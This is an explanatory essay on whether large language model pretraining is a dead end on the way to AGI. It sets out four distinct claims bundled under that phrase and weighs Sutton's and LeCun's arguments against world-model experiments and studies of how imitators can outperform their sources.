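# Is large language model pretraining a dead end on the way to AGI?

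## What the dispute is about

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Developers train LLMs in stages. In the first and broadest stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. The companies that build the leading models hope that pretraining followed by further training will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, but here it means AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, unless a speaker defines it differently. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds the best humans at such work.

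Several researchers who helped create the field's main methods think large language model pretraining is a "dead end" on the way to AGI. That phrase covers at least four different claims, and people who use it often mean different ones. Readers need to know roughly how a model is made to tell the claims apart.

### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

Pretraining starts with a network whose weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and prominent critic of LLMs, puts a typical training set at about 20 trillion tokens, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. That is close to all the text publicly available on the internet.

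Take an invented case. The text so far is "She filled the kettle and made a pot of", and the network gives "tea" a probability of 0.60, "coffee" 0.25, "soup" 0.05 and everything else together 0.10. In the original, the next word is "coffee". The penalty for this prediction, the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token:

loss = −ln(0.25) ≈ 1.39

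The loss would have been 0.51 if the word had been "tea" and 3.00 if it had been "soup". A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make "coffee" slightly more likely in this context. If its probability rises to 0.30, the loss on this token falls to 1.20. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens, and developers track the average loss.

A network gets the lowest average loss by giving each continuation a probability equal to how often people write it. If writers continue the kettle sentence with "tea" 60 percent of the time, "coffee" 25 percent, "soup" 5 percent and something else 10 percent, the network above has an average loss of about 1.03, counting "something else" as one outcome. No other set of probabilities does better. A network that put 0.97 on "tea" and 0.01 on each of the other three outcomes would average 1.86. Whether the sentence is true or useful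 matters only so far as it affects what people write, which is why critics call pretraining imitation.

This stage produces the base model. It continues text, which makes it awkward to use as an assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question may be more questions. So developers fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example conversations that show the behaviour they want. The loss is the same as before, and the model still learns by imitation, but from better-chosen examples.

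Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently. The model tries things, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. The reward can come from people: raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second network to their choices so that it can score new ones. Or the reward can be verifiable, which means that an automatic check computes it. A program passes its unit tests or fails them, and the answer to a mathematics problem either equals the known answer or doesn't. Say the model makes eight attempts at such a problem and two of them end in the right number. Those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, and the update makes the steps of the two successful attempts more probable. Nobody had to write those steps out for the model to copy. (If all eight attempts fail there is nothing to reinforce, so a good deal depends on what the model could already do.)

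Today's leading models have been through a lot of reinforcement learning (RL). Transformer's July 2026 survey of the dispute, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes how they are trained. They first learn from human text, are then refined with feedback from people and increasingly from other AI systems, and then practice specific tasks in an RL "gym", after which their weights stay frozen. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) links trial-and-error training to the newer models' advances in problem-solving, at a time when LLMs have solved a string of decades-old mathematical problems. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel writes in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that current models "undergo a lot of RL", but he gives no figure.

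An argument against pure imitation therefore applies to the base model, but not automatically to the product. It needs a further claim, that RL adds too little or can't repair what imitation got wrong, and some critics make one. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview Patel published in September 2025, he pointed out to Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, that RL had taken a language model to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because working out the consequences of given assumptions is close to ordinary planning, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. Patel's reconstruction of Sutton's view adds that people build the practice environments and choose the skills, so even this stage depends on human input. Both replies may be right, but they are claims about RL as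 laboratories now practise it, and they don't follow from the observation that LLMs predict text.

### Four claims under one phrase

"Pretraining is a dead end" can mean any of the following.

1. *Insufficiency:* pretraining alone will not produce AGI, however much text and computation go into it.
2. *Wrong start:* no system that begins with pretraining will become AGI, whatever developers add afterwards.
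3. *Supersession:* a system that begins with pretraining may well become AGI, but systems built on other methods will then replace it.
4. *Diversion:* work on pretrained models draws money and talent away from something better.

Insufficiency, the claim that pretraining alone won't produce AGI, is the easiest to accept. AI labs accept it in practice, since they would have little reason to pay for RL if a bigger base model were enough. Wrong start, the claim that no further training of a pretrained model can lead to AGI, is much stronger, and a single counterexample would refute it. Defending it requires naming a defect that pretraining causes and no later training can remove. It also contradicts supersession, which is compatible with the pretrained system reaching AGI. Two people can therefore both call LLMs a dead end and disagree about whether an LLM will be the first AGI.

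The claim that pretraining diverts resources from other methods is largely independent of the other claims. Pretraining could lead to AGI in 2035 and still have diverted resources, if some neglected method would have reached it in 2030. It could also never lead to AGI and yet divert little, if its investors would not have funded anything else.

A person can accept insufficiency and supersession while rejecting wrong start and diversion. Suppose a laboratory pretrains a network, applies several years of RL, adds some way for it to keep learning on the job, and ends up with a system that can do the cognitive work of any skilled person. That system then helps design a successor that learns from its own experience and never needs human text. The base model was not AGI, but a system built from it was. Pretraining soon became obsolete, but the work on it was not wasted, because it led to the system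 that helped design the successor. This may not happen, but someone who expects it can agree with much of what the critics say.

### Where the main speakers stand

Patel holds something close to that position. He expects that a method which needs no initial human knowledge will eventually beat the best systems of its day, and that if LLMs reach AGI first, the successors they build will "almost certainly" follow Sutton's vision. But he thinks imitation could still play a part in the first AGI. He compares pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but which civilisation could hardly have developed without. He is not certain of this: "Maybe this won't work!"

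Sutton's position is harder to classify than it seems from the headline on Patel's interview, which has him calling LLMs a dead end. He said in the interview that a system without a goal is "starting in the wrong place". But when Patel pressed him on why one couldn't start with an LLM and add learning from experience, he conceded that nothing rules this out in principle. His objection was that in practice, historically, researchers who start from human knowledge get "locked into the human knowledge approach" and lose to people with more scalable methods. His position amounts to supersession plus a form of diversion, with wrong start as a rule of thumb based on the field's history.

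By 2026 Sutton's tone was milder still. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he calls LLMs an "amazing scientific breakthrough" that covers perhaps a fifth or a quarter of intelligence, and says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed, his former student and now co-founder of their company, accepts pretraining itself but objects that the model stops learning once people use it. Their algorithms train a network in how to learn as well as in what it knows. He thinks they would not work on an existing model, so a new foundation model would have to be trained with them from scratch. This view leaves room for pretraining in general but comes close to treating existing models as a wrong start.

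LeCun goes further than Sutton. In April 2026 he told an audience that the industry is counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence and that this is "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His main reason is that such systems cannot predict the results of their own actions. At Davos in January, he had said that "training LLMs" or "training on text only" would never get there, Fortune (2026) reports. Taken at face value, this means that LLMs are the wrong start. But in an earlier remark quoted by Transformer, he said that human-level AI will not come "just by scaling LLMs", which means only that scaling them is insufficient. These remarks leave unclear whether he would accept a pretrained language model as one component of a larger system. He is clearer about diversion, warning that the emphasis on LLMs risks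 stalling real progress, according to the summary in NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). François Chollet, co-founder of the benchmark organisation ARC Prize, said in an old podcast remark that OpenAI had set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years, as quoted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, now runs a company that aims to get past the "human data ceiling" of LLMs by building a "superlearner" that learns from its own experience, according to Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. His stated goal is superintelligence, as Kahn (2026) also reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The ceiling could be at or even above the level of a skilled human, so Silver's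 bet commits him to the view that LLMs will be superseded but leaves open whether they reach AGI first.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), which summarises his November 2025 interview with Patel, he expects more data, parameters and computation to keep helping but not to repeat the leaps of the past decade, and he thinks current models generalise far worse than people do. This amounts to saying that the whole current recipe, including pretraining, is insufficient, but it doesn't rule out starting with a pretrained model.

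The laboratories that train the leading models reject the view that pretraining is the wrong start, as their spending shows, but their people disagree about how much current models still lack for AGI. Adam Brown, a Google researcher, defended the potential of the current architecture in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos that human-level AGI was still five to ten years away, and his laboratory is also building models that simulate the world. OpenAI president Greg Brockman suggested in September 2026 that people may look back on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the arrival of AGI.

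### Why the definition of AGI changes the answer

Brockman's suggestion is at least arguable under his company's definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Business Standard's analysis of the launch, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3 percent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores don't show that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, particularly if physical work counts, and OpenAI's launch materials don't formally claim that it is AGI. But further gains of the same kind could settle the question under this definition.

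Patel uses a stricter standard. He thinks that "true AGI" must be able to learn continuously from its environment, taking in far more than an occasional reward, and that LLMs trained with verifiable rewards plainly can't do this. A model whose weights stay fixed after release fails this standard, however well it scores on benchmarks. Hector Zenil, a computer scientist interviewed by Nautilus, says AGI is most commonly defined as a machine that can do anything a human can, which is also a demanding standard. Transformer gives an easy counterexample: LLMs have taken in every driving manual but cannot drive a car.

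The two standards lead to different readings of Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. The same Astra model scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions and 99.9 percent under a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Someone who cares about results will conclude that Astra works out new rules as well as people do when it can remember what it tried, while someone who requires lasting learning will reply that it kept notes and its weights never changed. ARC Prize itself says the result does not prove AGI, because the environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world.

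Whether the four claims hold depends partly on how AGI is defined. On the OpenAI Charter's definition, existing models are already evidence against wrong start. If AGI requires lasting learning during use, insufficiency becomes true almost by definition, because a base model has stopped learning, and wrong start depends on whether anyone can give a pretrained model that ability. LeCun and Brockman do disagree, but less directly than their remarks suggest, because LeCun means an intelligence that can find its way around the physical world, while OpenAI's definition is about doing work better than humans.

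## What a model learns by predicting text

Sutton and LeCun point to different flaws that would make pretraining the wrong start. Sutton argues that a network that learns to predict human writing gains no knowledge of its own about the world, so later experience has nothing to build on. LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the world, and in the wrong form. Adding recorded video to the training data might address LeCun's objection, but it would not address Sutton's.

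### Sutton's argument from goals and ground truth

Sutton made his argument piecemeal in his interview with Patel. It has four steps.

1. A language model learns what a person would say in a situation. It doesn't learn what will happen there, or what would follow from its own actions.
2. Predicting text is not a real goal, because the prediction has no effect on which tokens arrive. Sutton follows the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. On that definition a system without goals isn't intelligent.
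3. Without a goal, no reply is better than any other. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that earns reward, but pretraining offers no such standard, so it has no ground truth.
4. A prior is an initial belief about some truth. If there is no truth about what to say, pretraining cannot supply a prior.

Patel disputed the first step. He said that imitating trillions of tokens requires modelling the world behind them, and that one can ask a model to predict a user's reply. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said it would not be surprised by a different reply, meaning that the reply would not change the model. Patel pointed to models that abandon a failing approach to a mathematics problem and start again, but that change occurs within one context, and Sutton wants a lasting one.

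Patel first answered the claim that language models have no goals by proposing next-token prediction as the goal, which Sutton rejected. Patel's better example was the Olympiad model, which developers had rewarded for solving problems. Given that example, Sutton's second step is true of base models but not of models after RL.

Patel challenged the third and fourth steps in his later essay. He calls imitation "short horizon RL", in which each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted the true token. He thinks it hardly matters whether the prior is called a world model or a model of humans, so long as it helps a system start learning from ground truth. He compares Sutton's complaint to telling someone pasteurising milk to stop boiling it because people will drink it cold.

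Much of this disagreement arises because a token plays different roles in pretraining and in use. During pretraining, the next token is an observation. Someone else wrote it without any influence from the network, so it can serve as ground truth for a prediction. When the model writes, the token is an action, and pretraining doesn't check whether the action was a good one. Sutton told Patel that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world gives back, which describes a model in use but not one in pretraining.

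Sutton is right that pretraining sets no standard for good actions, but it can still supply a prior. Learning how mathematicians' proofs continue also gives a model information about which steps a proof checker will accept. Patel's description of pretraining as "short horizon RL" doesn't help much here, because in ordinary RL the learner's action affects what it sees next, whereas the training text continues the same way whatever the network predicts. This was Sutton's point about goals. That leaves his first step, the claim that predicting people is different from predicting the world.

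### When predicting the writer means predicting the world

The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting a text can require abilities that writing it did not. One of his examples is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer of the line "8633, 89, 97" only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but the network sees the product first and has to predict 89. If it has learned only that a two-digit prime comes next, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over all 21 of them, for a loss of ln 21 ≈ 3.04 (counting the number as one token). A network that can factor 8633 puts nearly all its probability on 89, so its loss is close to zero.

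Reports of experiments have the same property. A lab report might say that a pendulum one metre long took 2.0 seconds to swing out and back, then give the time for a pendulum four metres long, which the student read off a stopwatch. When predicting the second time, a network that has learned only that longer pendulums swing more slowly will spread its probability over many values, while one that has learned that the time grows with the square root of the length will favour 4.0 seconds. In this case, predicting what the student wrote and predicting what the pendulum did are the same task, so Sutton's distinction doesn't apply. Yudkowsky credits Sutskever with the general claim that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes of which the text is a shadow.

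This argument shows what pretraining rewards, but not what a given network will learn. Commenters under Yudkowsky's post accepted that the objective keeps rewarding improvement past human ability. Some objected to his stronger claim that the task is harder than "being an actual human", because we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a real system will reach. Passages that reward calculation may also be rare, and a network can often get most of the benefit from a shortcut, such as predicting the values that lab reports usually contain.

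Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that an AI is a next-token predictor only at the level at which a person is a predictor of the next piece of sense data. Knowing that training scores a network on its next-token predictions doesn't tell us what the trained network computes to make them.

The effects of actions are harder to learn, because watching what happens after other people act can mislead. Suppose a hospital has 100 severe and 100 mild cases of a disease. Doctors give a drug to 90 of the severe patients, of whom 36 die, and to 10 of the mild ones, of whom 1 dies. Among the untreated, 6 of 10 severe patients and 18 of 90 mild patients die. Overall, 37 percent of treated patients die, compared with 24 percent of untreated ones. A network trained only on treatments and outcomes would predict more deaths after the drug, and it would be correct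 about the records. But anyone who used that prediction to choose a treatment would withhold a drug that lowers the death rate from 60 to 40 percent in severe cases and from 20 to 10 percent in mild ones.

Text differs from such bare records because people write about causes. They mention how ill the patients were, describe randomised trials and explain why a naive comparison goes wrong. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) note in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that language models learn causal links that researchers had thought impossible to learn from passive observation. This weakens Sutton's first step for actions that people have tried and described. Text doesn't help much with an action nobody has tried, or with the model's own particular circumstances.

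### Evidence from Othello and planetary orbits

Researchers can test whether networks build models of what lies behind their data, and they began with board games. In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board. Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves, with no picture of the board, and reported in 2023 that its internal activity represented the state of the game. Such studies usually use a probe, a simple model trained to predict the state of the board from the network's activations. Nanda and colleagues found that the results depend on whether the researcher uses a fixed description of the board or one that flips with whose turn it is.

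*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, a 2026 paper, reviews such work and reports that researchers have also found geographical coordinates and some basic physical concepts inside networks. But it lists failures in tracking a changing state and in causal reasoning over several steps, and calls the models "often reactive rather than truly predictive".

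A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested how networks handle a new task. They pretrained several kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. Each network's top prediction was then a legal move about 90 percent of the time. Next, they fine-tuned the networks on small datasets in which each board position had a random label, 0 or 1. If a network relies on the board position, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and should tend to give different labels to games that reach different boards.

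The pretrained transformer, the kind of network behind today's LLMs, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer that had never seen Othello before the labelling task scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining had therefore not helped the transformer on either measure, though it did help other designs treat identical boards alike. When the team fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had squares wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves. The network had apparently kept as much of the board as it needed to predict moves.

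The same team's best-known experiment uses orbits, because the history of astronomy offers a natural comparison. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which predict their positions very well. Newton found the force that produces the ellipses, and his law also applies to problems unrelated to orbits. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, turned the planets' positions into 20 billion tokens and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

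They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For orbits in our solar system, they supplied 1 percent of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. After fine-tuning it further on 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula in each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

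A follow-up complicates this apparently strong evidence for Sutton. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the network that Vafa's team had released and traced part of its failure to its tokens. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. The network starts with no information about which bins are close together, so it has to learn this from data. It had done so only roughly, and the best linear fit of position from its token representations had an R² of about 0.86. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

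Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with numerical coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. The new networks predicted orbits better than token-based ones, but they still didn't consistently learn Newton's law. What they learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100, a probe could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, it recovered the forces (about 0.999) better than the shape.

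There is a simple reason why two positions push the network towards forces. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

A network that sees only a planet's last two positions also needs the acceleration, which gravity determines, to predict the next one. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The ellipse also gave better long-range predictions, because it is less sensitive to noise. Training therefore rewarded a network with a long memory for learning Kepler's description, which is true but doesn't carry over to other problems.

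Sutton made this point more generally in the interview. He told Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but when there are several, nothing in the method favours the one that generalises well. In his view, people adjust the system until it generalises well. The orbit work fits this uncomfortably well, since Liu and colleagues knew which law they wanted and shortened the context until it appeared. They also relied on probes, which showed that the forces are present in the network. That is a weaker finding than success on Vafa's test of new tasks.

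The orbit networks were trained only on coordinates, whereas an LLM's training text includes Newton's law, its derivation and thousands of worked problems, so the LLM doesn't need to rediscover the law. The experiments are more relevant to another part of Sutton's case as Patel reconstructs it, the claim that an LLM trained on the writing of 1900 could not have come up with relativity. They give some reason to doubt that accurate prediction alone leads to new laws, but they don't show that an LLM lacks a usable model of things people have already explained.

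A more relevant test for language models themselves is whether they can predict what an action will do. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes WebDreamer, a system in which an LLM writes out what each possible click on a web page would lead to before it chooses one. On benchmarks such as VisualWebArena, WebDreamer did substantially better than systems that react without looking ahead, which is evidence against the claim that LLMs can't predict consequences at all. A real weakness is that its forecasts became considerably less accurate as it looked more steps ahead.

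Part of the remaining dispute is about words, as Patel suspected. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines a world model as any system with a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for how actions change states, and it counts LLMs as a special case. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains how next-token prediction can train such a model. The model learns the probability of a result given an action when the text describes a situation, then the action, then the result, and it learns which action people take when the action comes last. The survey adds that further training on records of actions and results improves the predictions beyond what ordinary text achieves.

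*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) attributes many LLM failures, such as invalid actions and losing track of a changing situation, to the training objective, which models what an observer sees rather than the hidden state that produces it. The paper acknowledges that its results don't support a general verdict on LLMs, and says next-token prediction may be enough if developers add ways to track the state.

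### LeCun's argument from the medium

LeCun's case against training on text alone starts with the amount of data. In February 2026 remarks quoted in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he put public internet text at about 10¹⁴ bytes and said a child takes in roughly as much through vision in four years. Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* reports a 2023 version of the comparison, and IT之家 gives the calculation behind the 2026 one.

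| | Text | Child's vision | Vision ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 version | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 2 years awake at 20 MB per second ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 30 |
| Newer version | 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes | 4 years awake at 2 MB per second ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes | about 1 |

LeCun's later version uses a child two years older, yet the child's data advantage over the LLM falls from thirtyfold to nothing, mainly because he cut his estimate of the optic nerve's data rate by a factor of ten. If the two now receive equal amounts of data, quantity can't explain why only the child learns to clear the table.

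Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A camera that records a brick wall at 2 megabytes a second for 16,000 hours also produces about 10¹⁴ bytes. The sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude" takes about 50 bytes, but learning that from video would take a lot of footage. LeCun says that 10¹⁴ bytes is only half an hour of YouTube uploads, so a single day's uploads contain 48 times as much data as all public text. He argues that video teaches more because it is redundant, repeating the structure of the world in many forms. That could well be right, but it is an argument based on the content of video rather than its size in bytes.

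Lupyan and colleagues defend text on this ground. They describe language as a compressed model of the world built over many generations. Their clearest example is number words. Almost nobody could invent them, but children learn them easily, and people without them have trouble with exact quantities even when they live in a society that counts. They also cite research showing that people born blind learn a good deal from language about how things look. These people have touch and movement, so they aren't a test of learning from text alone, but their intelligence doesn't depend on receiving 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerve. Lupyan and colleagues accept that data without language should be enough for the intelligence of other animals. That concession applies better to the abilities LeCun likes to mention, such as a cat's, than to mathematics or law.

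Some models, including Gemini, which Google designed in 2023, train on images, audio or video as well as text, so they don't learn only from text. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun responds that turning images into tokens and mixing them with text still misses most of how the physical world works. His argument then depends on whether token prediction suits continuous, noisy data, and no longer on the volume of data.

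His explanation starts from the fact that a vocabulary is finite. A language model can give "tea" and "coffee" a probability of one half each without having to blend them. A video model that must produce a single best frame has no such option. Suppose a pixel will be either black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the penalty is the squared error. A prediction g then has an expected penalty of ½g² + ½(1 − g)², which is lowest at g = 0.5, so the model outputs grey. Do this for every pixel and the result is the blurry average that LeCun describes. The blur comes from demanding one answer, however, and a model that assigns probabilities to several possible frames and picks one can avoid it. LeCun also has a deeper objection, that such a model wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as the path of every droplet when a bottle smashes. (His own architecture predicts an abstract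 summary of the scene instead.)

The orbit experiments partly support LeCun. Cutting space into thousands of unrelated tokens damaged the network's sense of distance, and plain coordinates worked better. But Liu and colleagues fixed this with the same kind of transformer, still predicting the next observation. Orbit data is much cleaner than data from a kitchen, though, so the fix may not work on the data LeCun has in mind.

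LeCun's best evidence is practical. Systems that pass professional exams have not given us a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere. But systems that learn from video haven't either, which suggests that physical skill is difficult for every current method, not only those that begin with text. According to 林 in *楊立昆再潑LLM冷水*, Adam Brown made another reply when he debated LeCun. LeCun had stressed that a child learns much more than a model from the same amount of data, and Brown answered with the example of AlphaGo, which shows that a system that learns slowly can still overtake people.

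### Do children learn by imitation?

If people become intelligent partly by imitation, starting AI with imitation seems less strange. Patel told Sutton that children copy the sounds their mothers make, then words, then more complex skills. Sutton disagreed. He sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes without examples of the right movements, and he said that imitation is not among the basic animal learning processes known in psychology. When Patel brought up school, Sutton called it an exception that no one should base a theory on, since squirrels learn about their world without it.

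A child who watches an adult speak doesn't observe the commands that the adult's brain sends to the tongue, so it has to try sounds until one matches. A language model, by contrast, receives the exact token it should have predicted, in the same form as its own output. Human imitation therefore needs trial and error in a way that pretraining doesn't, and in that respect Sutton is right that children don't learn as LLMs do. But the child still has the adult's word as a target, which is roughly what Patel claimed when he said that imitation guides the learning.

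Patel's stronger example comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so it doesn't poison anyone. No one person could reason out the whole procedure. Young hunters copy their elders and perhaps make small changes, and the method improves over generations. Sutton agreed with this account but called such learning "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction.

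By then they were disagreeing mostly about what a theory of intelligence should explain. Patel wants to know why people can reach the moon and no other animal can. Sutton thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding a person, and that language is a thin layer on top. Neither cited a study of infants, so Sutton's sweeping claim about psychology is supported only by his own assertion. For AI, though, language may be the valuable part, since most of the cognitive work that people would pay a machine to do depends on it.

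The analogy settles less than both men seemed to hope. Patel later conceded that people don't learn from their culture by anything like next-token prediction, and suggested that the two might be related as birds are to planes. Sutton expects one agent to learn about the world and later agents to start as copies of it, so that they don't have to repeat a childhood as each person does. He thinks this would save far more than learning from people. So he doesn't object to a learner starting with knowledge it didn't gain itself, as long as that knowledge came from experience and the learner can keep checking it.

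## Whether an imitator can surpass the people it imitates

A base model learns about the world by being trained to predict what people write. Critics often infer that such a system can't surpass humans, since a perfect copy of human output would be exactly as good as the original. This is a theorem in one simple setting, but it depends on how the model picks its output.

### Outvoting the blunders

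*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a network that perfectly learns the combined behaviour of several experts who face the same situations equally often. The network gives each action the average of the probabilities the experts give it, so its expected score is the average of theirs. If three players score 40, 50 and 60 percent, the network's expected score is 50 percent. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so the network can't have a higher expected score than the best expert.

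This holds if the network picks actions at random according to the probabilities it has learned. Developers can change that with a setting called the temperature, τ, which turns the learned probability p(y) of each option y into

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the options. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they were. As the temperature falls towards 0, the network picks the most probable option more and more often. (Zhang and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, but it has the same limit.)

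Suppose three chess players face a position with one good move. Each plays it 40 percent of the time and otherwise makes a blunder, and each has a different favourite blunder. In their combined games, the good move has a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.2. At a temperature of 1, a network trained on those games plays the good move 40 percent of the time, just as the players do. At 0.5 it plays the good move 57 percent of the time, and at 0.1, 99.7 percent. At that lowest temperature the network almost always gets the position right, though each player usually gets it wrong, because the good move is the only one the players have in common.

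If they all favour the same blunder, and it has a probability of 0.6 in the data, lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes the network much worse than the people it learned from. It then plays the good move less than 2 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human games from the chess site Lichess. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the text of each game, which contained the moves and the result but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network was trained only on players rated 1000 or below, another on players up to 1300 and another on players up to 1500. The researchers then rated each network by having it play the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. They surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory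 predicts.

The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the expected chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in the average position, but by more than 5 in some. That fits the explanation, because a weak player can play sensibly for thirty moves and then lose the game with one blunder.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its data lacked diversity. A player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player who makes scattered mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety in the datasets that included stronger players. This result is suggestive, but it comes from only three datasets and leaves out most of the middlegame, where few positions occur twice.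 A small network that isn't given the board position might also just stop improving at about 1500, which would explain why two different training sets led to the same rating.

None of this is close to superhuman chess. The lowest Stockfish setting in the study had a rating of 1552. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown that a model can remove errors, and that they offer no evidence it can find solutions beyond a human expert. Still, their result refutes the general claim that an imitator can't surpass the people it imitates.

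### Combining what different people know

A language model can also draw on more knowledge than any one of its sources has. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied how this works using a set of linked facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, had them write short texts, and trained small language models on those texts.

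When the experts' mistakes were random, averaging across 100 experts who each had only a fifth of the facts right let the model answer over 80 percent of questions correctly. But real misconceptions are seldom random. Most people who get a legal question wrong, for example, may get it wrong in the same way.

A model can still do better than the majority if the people who know a subject write more about it. Suppose 90 people share a misconception and each write about it once, while 10 specialists each write 20 correct passages. The data then contains 200 correct passages and 90 wrong ones. In the simulations, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew as little as 1 percent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Combining the knowledge of different experts probably accounts for much of what makes chatbots impressive,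 since hardly anyone is an expert in medicine, tax law and Portuguese grammar.

Questions that no single source could answer are harder. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required two facts known to different experts. For example, a question might ask where a person's employer has its headquarters, when one expert knows the employer and another knows the city. A model with 1 billion parameters had learned nearly all the single facts, but it answered only 34 percent of the combined questions correctly when it had to reply immediately. Guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored about 20 percent. The model scored over 60 percent when it could write out the intermediate step.

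Writing out the step helps because an expert did know each part. This makes the ceiling somewhat less firm for models that reason at length before they answer, since a long chain of known steps can lead to a result nobody has reached. At the debate The Decoder covered, Adam Brown pointed out that models can solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. But a new problem may need only known methods in a new order. And the models that do best on such problems have been trained with RL, so their results don't show what imitation achieves alone.

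Both studies assume that the writer and the model face the same question with the same information, so they leave out another way for an imitator to surpass its sources. The assumption fails for Yudkowsky's list of factored products, because the model has to find the factors that the writer started from. Similarly, a published result may have taken its author a year of work, and a model that could predict it from the introduction would be doing something the author could not.

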